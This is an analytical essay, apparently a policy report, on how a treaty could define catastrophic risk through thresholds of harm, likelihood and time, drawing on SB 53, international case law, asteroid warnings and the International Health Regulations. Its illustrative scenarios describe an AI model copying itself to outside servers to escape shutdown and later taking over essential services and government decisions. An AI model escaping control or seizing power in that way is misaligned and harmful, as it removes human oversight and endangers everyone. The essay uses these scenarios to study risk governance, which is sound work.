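California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, measures harm instead. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from one of several causes:

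- help from the model in creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks or serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- the model's escape from its developer's control

The law excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, risks from information that is already public, and lawful activity by the federal government. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 casualties. Nothing about AI changes at either figure, but a developer can at least tell what it must assess under the law.

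California's threshold of fifty people is one sixteen-millionth of the 10% threshold, and a single airliner crash can kill more. The bill's list of causes excludes most ordinary accidents, and its duties are fairly light. According to CalMatters, large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage safety and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Few governments would let foreign inspectors into a laboratory because 51 people might be hurt, so a treaty could use California's method with a higher number.

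The Red Lines call aims to prevent loss of control itself, whereas California's SB 53 treats an AI system's escape as one possible cause of a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a developer therefore has to consider whether an escape could lead to casualties or damage on the required scale.

### Gains and losses

Lowering the threshold improves the evidence most for hazards that have happened before. Epidemiologists have records of many outbreaks that killed thousands or millions of people, and can use them to estimate the chance of a larger one. For AI, there are far fewer past events to count, whatever the threshold. Governments also agree more easily on a lower threshold, but some of that agreement may disappear when they have to choose a number. A threshold can prompt action in time if it is set at an early event, such as a loss of control or an outbreak, but not if it requires a confirmed death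 toll of 800 million.

The drawback of a lower threshold is that it includes ordinary disasters. Researchers record several hundred natural disasters a year, and many would meet the Commission's definition. A body responsible for all of them would spend its time on floods and earthquakes, because those happen every month and have victims who need help now. Preparation for a pandemic that might come once in several centuries would get, at most, the remaining staff and money.

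A treaty could limit this by attaching different duties to different thresholds. It could require a report of any laboratory accident that might injure 50 people, but allow inspections only when there is a risk to a tenth of humanity or an identifiable route to something worse. The US Act is only a partial precedent, because it defines two levels of risk but requires the same assessment of both.

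This scenario shows how far apart the thresholds are. An AI model copies itself to outside servers, and its developer can no longer shut it down. Three months later, a terrorist group uses the model to make and release a virus. By month 4 the virus has killed 60 people in one city, and by month 6 the country's hospitals and food deliveries have failed. By the end of the third year, 960 million people have died, or 12% of humanity. Most governments survive, and the world economy recovers within twenty years.

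| Threshold | Does the scenario meet it? | When could an observer confirm this? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of meaningful human control | Yes | At the start, before any deaths |
| SB 53's 50 casualties | Yes | Month 4 |
| Disaster, as the International Law Commission defines it | Yes | About month 6, in the first country |
| Serious harm or setback to civilisation, in the US Act | Yes | Open to argument, because the Act has no number |
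| Death of 10% of humanity | Yes | During year 3 |
| Global collapse | No | By about year 3, when most governments are still working |
| Permanent loss of potential | No | About year 20, after the recovery |
| Human extinction | No | Once the pandemic is over |

A treaty about risks could apply earlier than these dates if its parties accepted a forecast. But in month 3, a predicted death toll of 12% of humanity would be one estimate among many, and a government that wanted to keep its borders open could cite a lower one. The failure to shut the model down would already be a fact by then, although the control threshold would never have applied if the terrorists had made the virus without AI.

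Suppose instead that nobody releases a virus. Over twenty years the escaped model takes over essential services and then most government decisions, while people stay healthy and the economy grows. The takeover causes no deaths and little or no damage. The Commission's definition would not apply either, because none of its four outcomes has occurred. The US Act might cover the result as a setback to civilisation, and a curtailment threshold would cover it if people could never regain control. Loss of human control is the only threshold in the table that an observer could have confirmed at the start. A treaty with a threshold based on deaths would therefore need a second test for outcomes like this, such as whether people could still change who or what governs them.

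## How likely and how soon

A treaty also needs tests of likelihood and time, because a threshold for harm alone would cover almost everything. Any laboratory that stores dangerous viruses has some chance of starting a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. An asteroid big enough to end civilisation will almost certainly hit the Earth in the next hundred million years. Few governments would accept inspections because of either risk.

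### Pathways, chances and numbers

The loosest test of likelihood is the "plausible pathway" that Rhodes and Kemp use. A state would meet it by explaining how a hazard could lead to catastrophe, without estimating the odds. This suits dangers with a known mechanism but no past events, such as mirror bacteria. But a chain of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

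In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden refer to a probability but give no threshold. They write that many experts see a "non-trivial chance" that AI threatens humanity's existence. They also call the risk "non-zero", a much weaker claim, since almost any event has a non-zero chance. What counts as trivial depends on the stakes. Most people would ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of rain but refuse to board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing.

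A numerical threshold removes this ambiguity. The Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit that proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, suggested one for general-purpose AI in a 2024 Time article. A developer could continue if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of its model was below, "say, 0.002% per year". According to the article, people accept this safety threshold for nuclear reactors.

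To compare a yearly figure with an estimate for a century, suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability *r* every year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *r*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The risk over the whole period is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He admits that the figure is very rough, according to the Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024). He left it unchanged in a 2024 update, although he had become less worried about climate change and more worried about nuclear war. If the risk r is the same every year, then 1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 1/6, and r is about 0.18%.

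| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002%, the suggested limit for one AI model | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.01%, the 1 in 10,000 that a Red Lines organiser mentioned | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.18%, equivalent to Ord's estimate | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |

Ord's figure is about ninety times the suggested limit, but it covers every cause of existential catastrophe, while the limit applies to each AI model separately. If ninety models each had the maximum permitted risk, and the risks were independent, their combined risk would roughly equal his estimate. A drafter who wanted to limit the total risk would have to divide it among developers, much as a fisheries treaty divides a catch.

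The comparison with reactors is also generous to AI, because the same probability is far less acceptable when the possible harm is so much larger. A reactor accident can force a region to evacuate, whereas loss of control over an advanced AI system might kill everyone. If it did, a 0.002% yearly chance would mean 160,000 expected deaths a year from each model.

The formula assumes that the risk stays constant. If all of Ord's 1 in 6 risk fell within the next ten years, the yearly risk would be about 1.8%, ten times the figure in the table. A treaty with a numerical limit should therefore state the period as well as the percentage.

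States would also have to agree on whose estimate to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% by 2100 is about 0.0016% a year, just under the suggested limit. The concerned group's estimate of 20% is about 0.29% a year, more than a hundred times the limit. Reactor engineers can calculate risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup power, then check the result against roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, but there is no comparable record for advanced AI.

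### The precautionary principle

When nobody can reliably quantify a risk, governments often appeal to the precautionary principle. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment merely because the science is uncertain.

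Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle demands. Druzin and colleagues cite the jurist James Crawford for a weak reading, under which the principle allows states to regulate an uncertain risk but does not require them to. Even the weak reading can help a government in a trade dispute. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a state may base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

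On a stronger reading of the precautionary approach, the state must act. The most demanding version also reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to carry on a dangerous activity must show that it is safe. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic came close to this. States that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that it would not endanger human health. But in a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

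Critics object that precaution can forbid too much. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strict precautionary principle would block regulation as well as the risky activity, because regulation carries its own risks. For example, a rule that delayed medical AI could lead to preventable deaths. Sunstein does support an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks that nobody can assign a probability to, though he would still have regulators choose the cheapest effective means.

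His exception would need careful wording in a treaty. Forecasters have assigned probabilities to extinction from AI, so a government could argue that the exception no longer applied. The drafter could prevent that argument by referring to risks whose probability nobody can estimate *reliably*.

### Do states already have a duty to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. Their argument has four steps:

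1. Scientists disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, and the damage would be irreversible. AI is therefore the kind of uncertain threat that the precautionary principle addresses.
2. The principle has spread from environmental law to health, chemicals and biotechnology, and is now a general principle of international law.
3. It requires states to act. In a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks".
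4. The right to life makes the duty enforceable. Human rights bodies already expect states to protect people from natural disasters and to license and supervise dangerous activities, including those of private companies.

The second step is the weakest, and several authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite in their footnotes count against it. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. In the 2011 seabed opinion, the judges found only "a trend" in that direction. Arie Trouwborst, a scholar they also cite, concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle applied only to the environment. States can agree to precaution in other fields, as they did in the treaties on chemicals and food safety, but they have not done so for AI.

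The International Court of Justice used the same "plausible indications" wording in its 2025 climate opinion. That strengthens the third step, but only for environmental harm. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also endorsed precaution in its 2019 guidance on the right to life, in a passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

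A better argument might leave out the second step and rely on the right to life alone. The Committee's guidance requires states to take care against "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and those threats need not be environmental. But this would not settle the matter for the two leading AI powers. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, and the United States has ratified it but does not let individuals complain to the Committee. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life binds every state as customary law. The customary ban on arbitrary killing is well established, but a customary duty to regulate a technology whose dangers are disputed is much less so.

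Even if the whole argument succeeded, each state could choose how to meet the duty. A government that commissioned a risk assessment and licensed its largest developers might comply. States would still have to negotiate any common limit or right to inspect one another's laboratories.

### Two clocks

Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in 30 years, and a mission to deflect it would take 15 years to design, build and fly. The harm is 30 years away, but the mission has to start within 15 years. After that, it would be too late to prevent the impact, even though the impact would still be years away.

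A treaty that used only the first timescale could respond too late or too early. In the table, a threat counts as acute if the harm is ten years away or less. The figures are invented.

| Hazard | Years until harm | Years needed to prevent it | Last useful start | When the ten-year rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | 30 | 15 | Year 15 | Year 20, five years too late |
| Gap in safety checks on DNA orders | 8 | 1 | Year 7 | Now, seven years before the deadline |
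| Loss of the skills needed to replace an AI system | 40 | 30 | Year 10 | Year 30, twenty years too late |

A fifty-year limit would catch all three in time, but it would also turn many distant problems into emergencies.

Kohler's test of urgency in The Regulatory Review uses the second clock. It sets no date, because urgency depends on how fast the cost of acting rises or whether the risk is about to become unmanageable. The asteroid would probably count as urgent well before year 15, because halving the time before impact roughly doubles the change in speed needed to make it miss.

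He is particularly concerned about biological risks, because one state's failure to act can greatly increase the burden on others or make the danger impossible to control. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month. If a treaty allowed a month for consultation, an outbreak in one hospital could spread across a continent in that time.

Kohler's test has gaps too. He doesn't say how fast the cost has to rise, and he sets no minimum probability, so a very improbable danger could be urgent. The test may also stop applying too soon. A risk that is already unmanageable is no longer *about to* become so, although governments could still store food or build shelters.

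A drafter could make the second clock more precise by recognising an acute threat when

years until harm ≤ years needed to act + safety margin

With a margin of five years, the asteroid would become an acute threat 20 years before impact. The date of the harm and the time needed to respond are both estimates, and a government that wanted to delay would choose the latest date and the fastest possible response. The treaty could instead require governments to assume the earliest credible date and the slowest credible response.

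### Imminence in court

International courts have usually considered timing when deciding whether a danger was "imminent". A leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared for the river's ecology and Budapest's drinking water, and later pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". Necessity can excuse a state for breaking an obligation only under strict conditions, one of which is that breaking it was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril".

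The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest. It took "imminent" to mean immediate or proximate, which is far more than possible. But it added that a long-term peril might be imminent once it was shown to be certain and inevitable, "however far off it might be".

Hungary failed this test because the dangers it feared were long-term and uncertain. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were complete, by which time it would have been too late to decide against building them. The Court also found that Hungary had other options, such as adding gravel to the riverbed or purifying the river water, and that their higher cost did not matter.

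An asteroid on a confirmed collision course could meet the Court's test for necessity 30 years before impact. A catastrophe with a 1 in 6 chance of happening could not, however near it was, because uncertainty defeats a plea of necessity. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, asks why the Court did not apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty cannot excuse inaction.

The strict test makes sense for necessity, which would otherwise let states escape their treaties too easily. A treaty that creates a duty to prevent catastrophe can set a lower standard. But a government that suspended a trade agreement because its partner was training a dangerous AI system might have to meet the strict test, unless the agreement contained a sanction clause like Kohler's.

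Human rights bodies have faced similar questions about time. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must protect a threatened person if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. This test suits immediate threats, such as a stalker, better than gradual ones, such as rising sea levels.

Ioane Teitiota, from the low-lying Pacific country of Kiribati, complained that New Zealand had violated his right to life by sending him back there. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020) rejected the complaint, with two members dissenting. According to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate litigation, the Committee accepted that sea-level rise was likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable, but found that 10 to 15 years gave its government enough time to protect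 the population. It also recognised that living conditions could become incompatible with a life of dignity before the country was under water.

The 10 to 15 years counted against Teitiota because he was challenging the deportation of one family at a particular time. Under a duty to prevent the harm, the same period could be a reason to start immediately, since sea walls and resettlement take years. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a danger 15 years away is too distant for a treaty, but it shows how a government could use the remaining time as an excuse to delay unless the treaty referred to the last chance to act.

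Druzin and colleagues cite a later case, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), as evidence that a threat to life need not be imminent. Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from the rising sea. The Committee considered a threat 10 to 15 years away, but it again found that there was still time for protective measures and that Australia had not violated the right to life. The islanders won on their rights to home, family life and culture, so the case gives only limited support to a duty based on the right to life.

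### Asteroids and the Red List

Two existing systems use numbers for both likelihood and time. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, works with a second group that plans space missions. Their criteria combine probability, size and, for two of the three responses, time:

- The network issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.
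- Authorities on the ground should start preparing if an object larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.
- Space agencies should start planning a mission if an object larger than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.

The limit for space missions is longer because a spacecraft takes longer to prepare than an evacuation. The system therefore takes some account of preparation time, though it uses fixed dates.

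Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across. Early observations showed a chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network issued a warning on 29 January 2025, after the probability of impact had passed 1%. NASA's estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, then fell below 0.01% within a week as new observations came in.

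The estimate rose to 3.1% because astronomers had narrowed down where the asteroid could be, not because it had become more dangerous. They begin with a wide band of possible positions on the day of the close approach. If the Earth covers a hundredth of that band, the chance of impact is about 1%. If better observations halve the band and the Earth is still inside it, the chance doubles. Usually the band shrinks until the Earth lies outside it, and the chance drops to almost zero.

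If the estimates are accurate, about 99 of every 100 objects with a 1% chance of impact will miss, so most warnings at that threshold will be false alarms. This is acceptable because a warning takes little effort and commits nobody to launching a mission. A treaty that imposed sanctions at a 1% probability would soon lose support. A treaty could instead copy the asteroid system by setting a low threshold for easy responses and a higher one for demanding responses.

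The system also varies its criteria with the size of the object, but 2024 YR4 was far too small to threaten humanity. For an asteroid that could kill everyone, a 1% chance would mean 80 million expected deaths, so governments should start work at a much lower probability.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature uses longer periods in its Red List of threatened species. One of its criteria is based on an estimated probability of extinction in the wild:

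| Category | Minimum probability of extinction | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 10% | 100 years |
| Endangered | 20% | 20 years or five generations, whichever is longer, up to 100 years |
| Critically Endangered | 50% | 10 years or three generations, whichever is longer, up to 100 years |

If Ord's 1 in 6 were a probability of extinction, humans would qualify as Vulnerable on the Red List, but not as Endangered. For humans, Endangered requires a probability of at least 20% within 100 years, because five human generations exceed the 100-year maximum. But Ord's figure also includes outcomes that people survive, and extinction would have to make up at least 60% of it to reach the 10% minimum for Vulnerable. The superforecasters' estimates of extinction by 2100, given earlier for five types of hazard, add up to less than 0.5%. The Red List classes humans as Least Concern.

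The Red List's percentages would be too high for a treaty. A 10% risk over a century is about 0.1% a year, fifty times the limit suggested for a single AI model. Conservationists use the list to decide which of thousands of species need help most, whereas a treaty would cover only humans. The list's practice of tying the time period to generation length is more useful, because a fixed number of years covers many more generations of mice than of elephants. A treaty could likewise set different periods for an outbreak and a slow political change.

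### Harms that build up slowly

Time limits are hardest to apply when a catastrophe cannot be dated to a single event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse.

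The smaller disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. Kasirzadeh argues that researchers usually treat these as social problems, separate from existential risk, and neglect how they could interact. For example, disinformation might weaken trust in elections and banks, and a later cyberattack could then cause a panic that the authorities could no longer contain.

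An invented example shows how a yearly limit could miss this. Suppose a serious shock has a 10% chance of occurring each year, and 1 shock in 10,000 would currently cause permanent collapse. The yearly risk is 0.001%, half the limit suggested for one AI model. If AI-driven disruptions double society's vulnerability every five years, the yearly risk reaches 0.002% after five years, 0.06% after thirty and 1% after fifty. The total risk over those fifty years is about 7%, compared with 0.05% if the yearly risk had stayed at its first-year level.

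A drafter could respond by testing the trend in a risk as well as its current level. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act already requires officials to forecast whether risks will rise over the next ten years. Kohler's urgency test would also apply if public trust or lost skills were quickly becoming harder to rebuild.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is still difficult to turn into a legal duty. She doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, but suggests finding them through risk assessment, historical precedents, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. Until someone finds them, a treaty could count any harmful use of AI as a small contribution to eventual collapse. It would be safer for a treaty to cover a disruption only if evidence showed that it was weakening a named system, such as electricity supply or payments, and that the damage was becoming harder to reverse.

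### Forecasts that change within months

A time limit based on a forecast could switch a treaty's duties on or off without any change in the underlying danger. The AI Futures Project, a research group that published a scenario called *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts several times in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario.
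- In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

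Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such a system soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of a report by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive forecast had given a chance of under 4% that the effect would be so large by November.

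If a treaty's strongest duties began when such a system was more likely than not to arrive within two years, then on this group's forecasts they would have applied in November but not in August. Governments could hardly have written regulations, trained inspectors and agreed on access to data centres in under three months.

A lower probability threshold would give more warning. A rule that applied at a 10% chance within two years would almost certainly have covered Kokotajlo's August forecast. The treaty could also make duties start as soon as a credible forecast crossed the threshold and end only after forecasts had stayed below it for a year. That would keep the duties from stopping and starting with each update, though it would impose some burdens after a false alarm.

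A forecast of a capability leaves open whether a catastrophe will follow, because a superhuman AI researcher might be safe, or its developer might keep it under control. Separately from their forecast, Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make such a system reliably pursue the goals they intend. A treaty would need to specify the event from which any time limits run. For AI, the last chance to act usefully may come before the capability arrives, because a developer might not be able to regain control afterwards.

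### Neither imminent nor probable?

In his chapter *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), the legal scholar John McGinnis argues against regulating AI for existential risks, which he describes as "not imminent" and "not probable". He argues that regulators could not tell which lines of research were dangerous, and would obstruct progress that brings large and certain benefits. He would postpone regulation until they knew more, and subsidise AI that poses no existential threat in the meantime.

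McGinnis's claim about imminence has become much less plausible since it was published, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. By November 2026, serious forecasters expected AI to outperform the best human researchers the following year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, but also notes that many people remain sceptical. Even a sceptic who expects the danger in 2045 has to consider how long it would take to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections.

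Waiting for more knowledge is sensible if it will arrive while there is still time to act. Astronomers could wait a few weeks for better observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4 because the possible impact was almost eight years away. With AI, the clearest evidence that a system is uncontrollable might come from losing control of it, when it may be too late to act.

"Not probable" is also the wrong standard for dismissing a danger of this size. If it means less likely than not, an asteroid with a 49% chance of destroying civilisation would need no response. The asteroid network acts at a probability of 1%, and reactor safety standards use far smaller probabilities. In the study of AI risk described above, the sceptical group estimated a 0.12% chance of catastrophe by 2100. Even that chance would mean nearly 10 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone.

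Druzin and colleagues answer the argument about benefits by distinguishing cost-effectiveness from a full comparison of costs and benefits. Under the Rio Declaration, states should choose cost-effective measures, but they do not have to prove that the benefits of acting exceed the costs. This is a fair reading, but it would not persuade a government that expects AI to cure diseases and believes a ban would lead to more deaths.

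McGinnis's strongest point is that regulators may be unable to identify dangerous research. Limiting computing power avoids part of this problem but may also stop harmless projects. Requiring large training runs to be reported does little harm if the fears prove wrong. A ban would do much more, so governments that propose one will need better evidence of the danger or a narrower description of what they want to prohibit.

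## A closed list or a general definition

After settling the tests of harm, likelihood and time, a drafter still has to choose between a closed list of named risks and a general definition that covers any risk meeting those tests.

Suppose one treaty lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts, while another covers "any event that could kill a tenth of humanity". A finance ministry can estimate what the first treaty will cost, and an official can tell within minutes whether it applies. But if scientists discover a fourth danger, the first treaty gives its parties no duty to act on it. The second treaty would cover the fourth danger at once, but its parties could still argue for years about whether the danger was large enough, and some governments would refuse to join because they could not tell what the treaty might later require.

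### When each is cheaper

Lawyers describe the choice between a closed list and a general definition as one between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar and economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because every driver has to guess what a judge would consider reasonable and the judge then has to decide.

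The cheaper option depends largely on how often the question comes up. Let F be the extra cost of writing a rule, r the cost of applying it to one case, and s the cost of applying a standard to one case. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when

F + n × r < n × s, or n > F / (s − r)

Suppose it would cost 20 million dollars to work out in advance which laboratory experiments are too dangerous, and 1,000 dollars to check each experiment against the resulting list. Without a list, experts must assess each experiment separately, at 50,000 dollars each. On these invented figures, the list is cheaper for more than 408 experiments. It would cost 30 million dollars instead of 500 million for 10,000 experiments, but about 20 million instead of half a million for ten.

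Global catastrophes are rare and differ greatly from one another, which favours a general definition. But much of what a treaty would regulate is routine. Companies fill orders for synthetic DNA every day, and checking each order against a list of dangerous sequences takes far less work than debating it. A drafter can therefore use a list for frequent decisions and a general definition for new kinds of danger.

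Standards are harder to apply to existential risk than to ordinary accidents. A court usually decides what was reasonable after an accident, when it can examine the damage, but the parties to an existential risk treaty would have to apply its definition before any catastrophe, on incomplete evidence.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates when a law's content is decided from how precise it is. A list with an entry such as "dangerous new technologies" would be vaguer than a general definition covering any event with at least a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity within ten years. A drafter who fears disputes can therefore make a general definition more precise without replacing it with a list.

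### From a list of diseases to four questions

The World Health Organization (WHO) has tried both approaches in the International Health Regulations, its binding rules on the international spread of disease. According to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*, the first version in 1951 covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. By 1981, after the eradication of smallpox, only cholera, plague and yellow fever remained. Doctors first described AIDS that year, but the WHO never added it to the list.

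In November 2002, people in the Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with an unfamiliar pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). *SARS and International Law* (Fidler, 2003) reported 3,235 probable cases in 24 countries and 154 deaths by mid-April 2003. Experts believed that China's secrecy had helped the disease spread, but Fidler concluded that China had broken no international obligation, because it had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

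The list didn't guarantee honest reporting of the diseases on it either. The epidemiologist David Heymann told the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that some countries had kept quiet about listed diseases to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies. A clear duty is easier to enforce than a vague one, but a government may still choose to break it.

WHO began revising the regulations in 1995, years before SARS made the case for change much stronger. The version that states adopted in May 2005 requires them to report any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Baker and Fidler (2006) point out in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* that "disease" now covers any illness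 or medical condition that could threaten people's health, whatever its source. This includes infections and poisonings, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

A health official would struggle to apply that definition directly in the middle of an outbreak. An annex therefore turns it into a procedure, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out in its current form:

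1. The official checks a short list of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. The state must report even a single case of any of them.
2. If the disease is not one of those four, the official checks a second list, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and West Nile fever. It ends with "other diseases" of special national or regional concern. The official must put any event involving these diseases through the four questions below.
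3. Any other event of potential international concern goes through the same questions, even if nobody knows its cause. Since the 2024 amendments, the annex specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause.
4. The official asks whether the public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions.
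5. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. If not, the official reassesses the event when more information arrives.

States have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to notify WHO. The non-binding guidance explains when to answer yes to the assessment questions. An impact can be serious before there are many cases, for instance if health workers are falling ill. Even enquiries from foreign officials or international media can indicate a risk of travel or trade restrictions.

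The first SARS outbreaks would have met the test early. Hospital staff caught the disease, which suggests a serious impact, and nobody knew its cause, which made it unusual. Meeting those two criteria would have been enough, even if nobody had identified or listed the virus.

### How well the four questions work

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the questions on 175 past events. One investigator answered them using only the information available at the time. Three experts, who did not know those answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

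| | Of international concern | Not of international concern |
|---|---|---|
| The four questions required a report | 44 | 80 |
| The four questions did not require a report | 2 | 49 |

The questions identified 96% of the events that mattered, but nearly two thirds of the reports would have been false alarms. Of the 46 events that mattered, 19 involved new pathogens, which no list of known diseases could have named, and another eight involved drug resistance. *An Awkward Fit*, a history of drug resistance in international health politics, describes a system that governments built to contain well-defined pathogens. A list of diseases would probably have missed resistance too, so it might have missed more than half of the events that mattered.

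The study tests the wording well, but it is a limited test of how governments behave, because the investigator applied the criteria strictly and did not have to protect a tourism industry. The vaguest questions also worked worst. The investigator's answers matched the experts' verdict only 50% of the time on whether an event was serious and 58% on whether it was unusual, compared with 81% on international spread and 96% on travel or trade restrictions. A chapter in *VULNERABLE*, a book on the law of Covid-19, finds that the annex is still ambiguous despite its guidance.

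Edelstein and colleagues consider the false alarms acceptable while reports are few, because missing a real emergency would be much worse. That reasoning works only if a report imposes little burden, as an asteroid warning does. It would not hold for a treaty that required an inspection or sanctions after each positive answer.

The regulations also provide some evidence on whether states will accept a general definition. They bind 196 countries, more than most treaties with lists. But the main duty is only to send information, and the regulations bind WHO's members automatically unless they opt out. Governments were more cautious about the 2024 amendments, which created a higher alert level called a "pandemic emergency". According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the new text applies to 182 of the 196 parties. Some of the rest, including the United States, rejected it, but several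 were only waiting for their parliaments.

The definition of a pandemic emergency is a useful model for drafters. A communicable disease must meet four conditions: wide spread across several states, more patients than health systems can treat, substantial social or economic disruption, and a need for rapid coordinated action. For each of the first three, a "high risk" is enough, so the alert can be issued before the damage occurs. Requiring all four conditions should also produce fewer false alarms than requiring any two.

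### Weapons defined by their purpose

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing or keeping any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. Lawyers call this a general purpose criterion. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a state may not grow tonnes of them to fill bombs. Because the ban isn't limited to a list of named organisms, it already covered weapons made with gene-editing tools that scientists invented forty years later.

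The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same approach for toxic chemicals and adds three lists, called schedules. The schedules mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, and they do not limit the ban. Chlorine is on none of them because industry uses enormous quantities of it, for example to treat water. It is still a chemical weapon when someone drops it on a town, and international investigators concluded that the Syrian air force did this in Douma in 2018. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, that year was not on the schedules either, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added Novichok agents to the schedules in 2019.

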